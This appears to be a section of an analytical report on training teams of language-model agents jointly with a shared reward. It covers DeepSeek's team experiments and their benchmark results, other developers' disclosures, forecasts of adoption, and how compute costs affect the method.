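The Chinese developer DeepSeek has disclosed more than OpenAI about the reward it uses to train teams. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on a model released in September, describes what the company calls preliminary experiments with a team mode for programming.

### How the teams work

A lead agent receives the task and creates named teammates, which stay available until the work is finished. A new teammate starts with either only its assignment or a copy of everything the lead has done so far. All the agents edit the same copy of the program, so each can immediately see the others' changes.

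Agents can message each other directly. A busy teammate receives a message at its next step, and an idle one starts working again when a message arrives. A shared task board shows who owns each task, which tasks must wait for others and which files each agent plans to edit. These file claims are only advisory, so two agents can still overwrite each other's work. The lead can interrupt a teammate, and it reviews and tests the combined program at the end.

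### A bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay

DeepSeek's reward has three parts, which can be written as

R = task score + collaboration bonus − latency penalty

The bonus encourages agents to delegate and communicate. The penalty depends on derived latency, which DeepSeek calculates from the critical path, much as General Reasoning did for Avalon.

Avalon's training stopped teams at a time limit, so a team that finished before the limit gained nothing by finishing sooner. DeepSeek subtracts a penalty for the time taken, which rewards speed in every attempt. If the penalty were 0.02 per hour, for example, a team that scored 0.6 would get 0.56 if it took two hours and 0.50 if it took five.

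If the penalty is too large, teams learn to give up early. On ProgramBench, the success rate of DeepSeek's teams rose by 2 to 3 percentage points per hour from the first hour to the eighth. If the task score were 1 for success and 0 for failure, a penalty of 0.03 per hour would on average favour teams that stopped after one hour. DeepSeek doesn't publish the size of the penalty or the bonus.

Samway and colleagues found that workers in prompted coding teams rarely messaged each other, a weakness the collaboration bonus addresses. But the bonus can reward unnecessary messages, just as Moonshot's could reward useless subagents. The latency penalty discourages these messages only when they lengthen the critical path. Moonshot phased out its bonuses during training, but DeepSeek doesn't describe doing so.

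### Whether the teammates are trained too

DeepSeek doesn't specify which agents' tokens its updates include. The lead is almost certainly trained, because a bonus for delegation can only work by changing the agent that delegates. The bonus for communication is weak evidence that the teammates were trained too, since they write many of the messages and the bonus would be more useful if they also learned. DeepSeek may have trained the agents jointly, or it may have used something closer to Kimi K2.5's scheme, which froze the subagents.

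It's also unclear whether these experiments affected the model that users can download. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek trained one model to imitate more than 40 specialised ones, which may or may not have included a model from the team experiments.

### The measured gain

DeepSeek tested teams and single agents on 172 ProgramBench tasks, with up to three attempts at each. An attempt succeeded if it scored at least 0.95. It also used FrontierSWE v2, a set of larger software projects, excluding those that need a GPU.

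| Test | Time limit | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench (successful attempts) | 1 hour | 12.79% | 13.59% |
| ProgramBench (successful attempts) | 8 hours | 20.39% | 30.04% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (average score) | 1 hour | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (average score) | 20 hours | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The team was ahead at every time limit on both tests. After eight hours on ProgramBench, about 155 of 516 team attempts had succeeded, compared with about 105 for the single agent. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of this gap would be 2.7 percentage points. The real error is probably larger, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, but a gap of almost 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance. After one hour, the gap was only about four attempts.

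The results don't show how much of the gain came from training. DeepSeek didn't include an untrained team in the comparison, and Samway and colleagues found that prompted teams can also beat a single agent on ProgramBench. The team and the single agent had equal time, but DeepSeek doesn't say they had equal numbers of tokens. For Avalon, extra tokens explained most of the gain. DeepSeek also compared its strongest team configuration with its strongest single-agent baseline. If it tried more configurations for teams than for single agents, chance alone would give the team an advantage.

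Still, DeepSeek's experiments are evidence that teams can help with long programming tasks. Avalon's largest teams, by contrast, did worse than a single agent on two of three coding benchmarks. DeepSeek's model is much larger and its agents had more time, either of which could explain the difference.

### What other developers have disclosed

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret, so a company that hasn't described team training may still be doing it. Among large developers, Moonshot gives the clearest account of which agents it didn't train.

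OpenAI has said that it trains models to cooperate, but it has not said which agents the training updates. Noam Brown said in the interview reported by 程 that GPT-5.6 was the company's first release with a fully developed multi-agent system. Users can choose an "Ultra Mode" that runs four agents by default.

Anthropic has published further tests of prompted teams. In one, agents built a computer game together, with or without assigned roles or a CEO agent. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. When the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, a smaller share of their proposed code changes ended up in the shared program. These results give Anthropic a reason to train teams but don't show whether it is doing so.

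Google and xAI also offer products in which several agents work on a task, but these don't reveal how the companies trained their models.

| Developer | Is the coordinator trained for teamwork? | Are the other agents trained with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Yes | No for K2.5 and K2.6, probably not for K3 |
| DeepSeek | Almost certainly, in experiments | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Probably | Unclear |
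| Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear |

### When team training would count as standard

To check a forecast that team training will become "standard", we need to know which developers count, how many of them must do it and what evidence is enough. One workable definition uses the six developers in the table and counts four of them as "most". A developer counts only if its own documents or a named employee confirm the practice for a released model. "Standard" can then refer to three different practices:

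| Practice | What four of the six would have to do | Public record in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator training | Train the coordinator on the team's result | Confirmed for Moonshot, likely for DeepSeek and OpenAI |
| Whole-team training | Update the weights behind every agent from the team's result | Confirmed for none |
| Whole-team training on long tasks | Do the same on tasks where an average attempt lasts at least two hours | Confirmed for none |

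General Reasoning has done all three with Avalon, but it isn't one of the leading developers. By this definition, none of the three practices is standard yet.

Coordinator training may already be standard, though the public record can't confirm it. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and OpenAI all do it, and each of the other three developers has an even chance of doing it, the chance that at least four of the six do is about 88%. Whole-team training is much less likely to be standard, because more of the developers whose practice is uncertain would have to be doing it. Moonshot probably isn't, so at least four of the other five would have to be. With even chances for each, the probability of that is about 19%. The even chances are an assumption, and both calculations treat the developers' choices as independent, although developers copy each other.

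A forecasting question should therefore allow the answer "unknown". If silence counts as "no", the question could resolve wrongly for years after the practice becomes common.

### What people have predicted

The following statements are mostly expectations about the direction of research, so they are easy to confirm and hard to refute. None gives a date by which whole-team training will be standard.

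The earliest and most direct forecast is Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025). It noted that many agent teams were "based on fancy prompts", called this "unlikely to persist", and expected multi-agent systems to become nearly ubiquitous. Its evidence included multi-agent products from several companies and job postings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

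So far, this prediction looks right about the direction. Moonshot described a trained coordinator six months later, and General Reasoning described a fully trained team after 15 months. But developers still use prompted teams, and some of the best results of 2026 came from them. The prediction has come true if it meant that developers would start training teams, but not yet if it meant that they would stop relying on prompts.

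Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had predicted the opposite, that people would have to design teams of agents carefully, much as they would build a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, an October piece that discusses the personal agents Dots and Muse, Mollick (2026) wrote that he had been wrong and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". This is good evidence that someone who studies organisations now sees less need for human design, but it does not imply that teams will be trained together, since a model can learn to organise work without that.

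In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) expects billions of persistent agents and suggests that a capability costing $1 million might cost $100 a year later. Neither prediction is specific to team training, and it is too early to judge them. In September he told Patel that there isn't yet good science on how teams perform at the scale of the Navier–Stokes run. So even a researcher at the company with the largest known team lacks the measurements needed for a precise forecast.

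Brown also expects large teams to help more with some tasks than others. According to 程, he considers mathematics well suited to parallel work and web research even better suited. But he guesses that 10,000 agents would gain little from writing a novel together. If he is right, developers may adopt team training for research long before they use it for every kind of task.

The main papers make more cautious forecasts. Zarov and colleagues point out that reasoning emerged when developers applied reinforcement learning to language models, and think shared rewards might produce new collective behaviour in a similar way. Avalon's increase in peer review fits this, but without a matching solo run it isn't clear that the shared reward caused it. Zarov and colleagues also think that training agents to cooperate could make it possible to automate whole companies, but they don't say when. DeepSeek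 plans to design and optimise its models and harness together. That could include team training, but a developer could also do it for a single agent.

A general AI timeline shouldn't be used to date wider adoption. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on AI systems that speed up AI research. Even if a real company automated its research on that schedule, its agents might cooperate because of their instructions, their general ability or joint training, and we couldn't tell which from the timeline alone.

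### Does learned teamwork overtake designed teamwork?

Mollick's argument relies on the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that larger models and more computation keep replacing elaborate rules written by people. Brown's slides cite it too. For teams, it suggests that developers should give agents simple ways to communicate and let them learn to organise themselves.

Brown gives reasons to expect this. 程 reports him saying that in many designed teams, two subagents with similar tasks can't ask each other for help. A subagent that doesn't understand its task can only send it back with a question or guess what the coordinator wanted. A designer can add a rule for each case, but every rule makes the system more complicated. An agent that can message anyone can handle both cases, if it has learned when a message is worth sending.

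However, good design still makes a large difference. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) drew on research into human management to organise agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol. They tested the agents on 23 of the hardest mathematics problems in the ArXivMath set.

| Organisation | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| Team of four | 57% |
| Organisation that works in phases | 78% |

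A simple system tended to stick to one line of reasoning. The phased system explored alternatives and had a team check each promising answer. The gap between the phased system and the team of four is only five of 23 problems, so it could partly be chance. The ten-problem gap between the phased system and the independent agents is harder to attribute to chance. On another benchmark, ProgramLab, choosing the better structure for the same ten agents gained up to 13 points.

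These results give developers a good reason to keep designing teams for now, especially since changing a design costs much less than a training run. Developers can also train agents inside a well-designed organisation. But Lattimer and colleagues don't compare their organisation with a jointly trained team, and their results don't refute the Bitter Lesson, which is compatible with designed systems winning for a while.

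The greater problem is that the Bitter Lesson favours learning in general, and a model might learn enough about teamwork from human text and single-agent training, without joint training. Park and colleagues gave teams of existing models a shared folder and no assigned roles. On a problem of packing shapes into a small space, four copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four independent copies and 0.894 for the best earlier result. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol compressed a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent copy and 2,461 for the best human solution.

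These teams had little designed structure, as the Bitter Lesson recommends, but Park and colleagues didn't train them together. If each new model gets better at teamwork without team training, hand-designed teams could disappear even if joint training never becomes standard. The argument would also be misleading if learning signals stay scarce, because the lesson works best when a developer can generate many attempts and score them easily. That is still difficult for teams on tasks that last hours.

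In other kinds of training, DeepSeek found that better tasks and environments accounted for essentially all the gains from its latest post-training, while the algorithms stayed conventional. A developer could conclude that team training needs no new algorithm, only suitable tasks, or that the same effort would be better used to add more single-agent tasks.

### Cheaper compute

If attempts get cheaper, a developer can afford more of them and average out more of the noise in a shared reward. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the sixteen Navier–Stokes runs would fall from $104 million today to $8 million in a year and about $600,000 in two. The cost of the long-task training example from the s³ section would fall from about $130,000 to $10,000 in the first year.

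Those figures are too optimistic for a leading developer, because the 13-fold estimate is for a user who can switch to whichever model reaches the score most cheaply. A developer training its newest model has to generate attempts with that model, so it benefits from better chips and software but not from a new, smaller model that matches last year's. The estimate applies better to small laboratories and hobbyists, who can train teams of smaller models as these improve.

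Brown suggests a 10,000-fold fall in one year, from $1 million to $100. At Epoch AI's rate, the same fall would take about three and a half years. A fall as fast as Brown's may be possible for a particular capability, but it would be a poor basis for budgeting team training.

Developers may also use the savings for harder tasks. If they double the length of their training tasks every four months and the size of their teams once a year, each attempt needs 16 times as many tokens after a year. A 13-fold fall in the price per token wouldn't fully offset that.

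Cheaper tokens reduce the cost of both training and prompting, so they don't make training a better deal by comparison. Hugging Face's trained pooling team breaks even after roughly 2,000 problems at any token price. Lower prices therefore help developers who want to train a team but can't afford it, but not those whose team has too little work to justify training.

Some of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's savings matter especially for teams of agents. A language model stores results for every token in its context so that it doesn't have to process the text again, and agents need this storage even while they wait for teammates. The main part of it takes 890 bytes per token in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, about a quarter as much as in its predecessor. Nine agents with 200,000 tokens each would need 1.6 gigabytes, compared with about 6.4 before. DeepSeek notes that charges for reusing stored context often make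 up a large share of what agents cost. The model also uses half as many parameters for reading as for writing, which helps when agents spend much of their time reading each other's work.

DeepSeek has also built much of the software that long team attempts require, though for ordinary agents. Its system can pause an attempt at any token, update the model, then continue from the same point without processing the earlier text again. It can also run millions of isolated workspaces at once. A developer that already has this infrastructure needs less work to add teams than one that has to build it first.

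Lower prices do less to reduce waiting time. If a test program takes an hour to run, every attempt that uses it takes at least an hour, however little the tokens cost. Running attempts in parallel gives each update more data, but the model still needs many updates one after another.

### Nine months from frozen subagents to a trained team

Moonshot published its account of K2.5's frozen subagents in February 2026, and General Reasoning published Avalon-M1 in November. These two publications may not be enough to show that the field went from training only the coordinator to training every agent in nine months, or that the leading developers will soon follow.

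Whole-team training, which Moonshot considered too unstable, soon worked for General Reasoning, so there is good reason to doubt anyone who says it is impossible. But the dates are a poor measure of how fast the method is spreading, because the two companies had different aims. Moonshot was building a leading model to sell, while General Reasoning chose a model behind the frontier to study how teams learn. No leading developer has confirmed that it uses the same method on its main model.

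Joint training also didn't begin in February. Zarov and colleagues cite 2025 work that used reinforcement learning to train language models for discussions with each other. Counting from that work, it took more than nine months to reach Avalon. Publication dates can also mislead in the other direction, since OpenAI may have trained large teams well before Brown talked about it. Failed attempts are less likely to be published, which makes progress look smoother than it was.

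Open recipes could speed up adoption. General Reasoning published its method even though it recognised this would make powerful teams easier to build, and Hugging Face has released a small example that anyone can run. These releases mostly help smaller groups, but the definition of "standard" above depends on six large companies.

A change within one company would be better evidence of a trend. If Moonshot started training its subagents in a future Kimi model, after defending its decision to freeze them, that would suggest that training the whole team had become worthwhile for a developer with a product to sell. Moonshot kept them frozen in K2.6, and probably in K3, which suggests that it is not yet worthwhile.
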